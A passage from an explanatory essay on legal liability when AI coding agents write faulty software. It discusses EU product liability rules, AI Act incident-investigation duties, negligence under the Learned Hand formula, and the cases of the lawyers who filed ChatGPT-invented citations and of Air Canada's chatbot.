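The customers in the payment incident could not use these rules, however, because the directive does not cover money lost through a double charge. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand: they will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The customers would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

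Suppose instead that a coding agent designs the software for a home insulin pump and makes a similar error. The controller orders a dose, but the confirmation arrives late, so the controller orders the dose again under a new identifier. The pump delivers both doses, and the patient is hospitalized.

The patient must normally prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Three sets of rules make this easier:

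- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a log with two doses seconds apart, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. This could include the specification, the test results and the agent's transcript. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
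- **Presumed defects.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that one caused the other.
- **Technical complexity.** Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly for technical or scientific reasons. The patient then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

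The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, but only with evidence. Without the presumptions, the patient would have had to prove a defect that nobody could explain, so the lack of anyone who understood the design might have protected the manufacturer. Now it may hurt the manufacturer, which has no designer to call as a witness. Experiments on the pump and reruns of the design task could help either side.

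A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This standard is objective, so it isn't enough that nobody at the company understood the code. A simple test with a late confirmation would have revealed the insulin pump's fault.

The disclosure rules cover only evidence that the manufacturer has. Patients have three years to sue once they know about the harm, the defect and who is liable, and their right to compensation generally lasts ten years, but an AI provider may have deleted the transcript after 30 days. Read literally, the rules don't treat a manufacturer as failing to disclose a transcript that no longer exists. This seems to reward companies for keeping few records, although they may then lack the evidence to rebut a presumption.

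It is also unclear whether the patient could sue the company behind the coding agent. Manufacturers of defective components can be liable, but the agent wrote a component of the pump and is not itself part of it. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that recent incidents have extended the debate to harm that AI agents cause during testing, before they go on sale.

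### Duties to find the cause

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system that reports a serious incident must investigate it. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But a package of amendments this year delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed final deadlines of December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others, so the duty may have little practical effect for a while.

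Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Under the code, they should provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

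Under the code, these providers should also decide in advance who inside the company answers for risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The payment company could benefit from this idea, because one engineer both wrote its specification and checked the result, so nobody independent could provide assurance.

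None of these duties is likely to apply to the payment incident. The payment service is ordinary code that follows fixed rules, so it probably isn't an AI system under the act, even though an AI wrote it. Double charges also wouldn't normally count as a serious incident, a term that mainly covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. European law therefore covers the causes of an AI system's behaviour much more fully than the causes of failures in ordinary software that an AI designed.

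### Negligence and unreviewed work

Negligence law asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the engineer in the payment incident had needed eight more hours, at $100 an hour, to read the rest of the code. The burden is $800. If 1,200 customers each lose $50, the loss is $60,000. If one in ten such services has a fault like this, and the extra reading would find half of those faults, the reading prevents an expected loss of $3,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $60,000). That is more than the burden, so skipping the reading was careless by this standard, and skipping a cheap test with a slow database was worse. These figures are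 invented, and courts rarely calculate so explicitly, but the comparison shows what evidence would matter.

A company that approves code without reading it would not have a complete defence just because other companies do the same. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugboats' owner liable for not having working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugboat owners didn't provide them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

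Some rulings on other kinds of AI output have also held the people or companies using the AI responsible. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI but held that they must check the result. The ruling applied court rules, not negligence law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

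Neither case concerned software design, and the law is largely unsettled on AI-written code that a person approved after reading part of it. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the payment company's customers would probably have a better claim in contract.

Legal claims can also discourage a thorough investigation. If the engineer writes in the postmortem that they read only a fifth of the code, a claimant's lawyer may use that sentence as evidence of carelessness. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. A company's postmortem has no such general protection, so the company's lawyers may prefer a vague one.

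Compensation can also end an investigation early. If a court presumes a defect, or the company settles, the claimant can be paid without anyone finding the cause. Trout and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would give companies a financial reason to keep the transcript and find the fault, even when nobody disputes that they have to pay.
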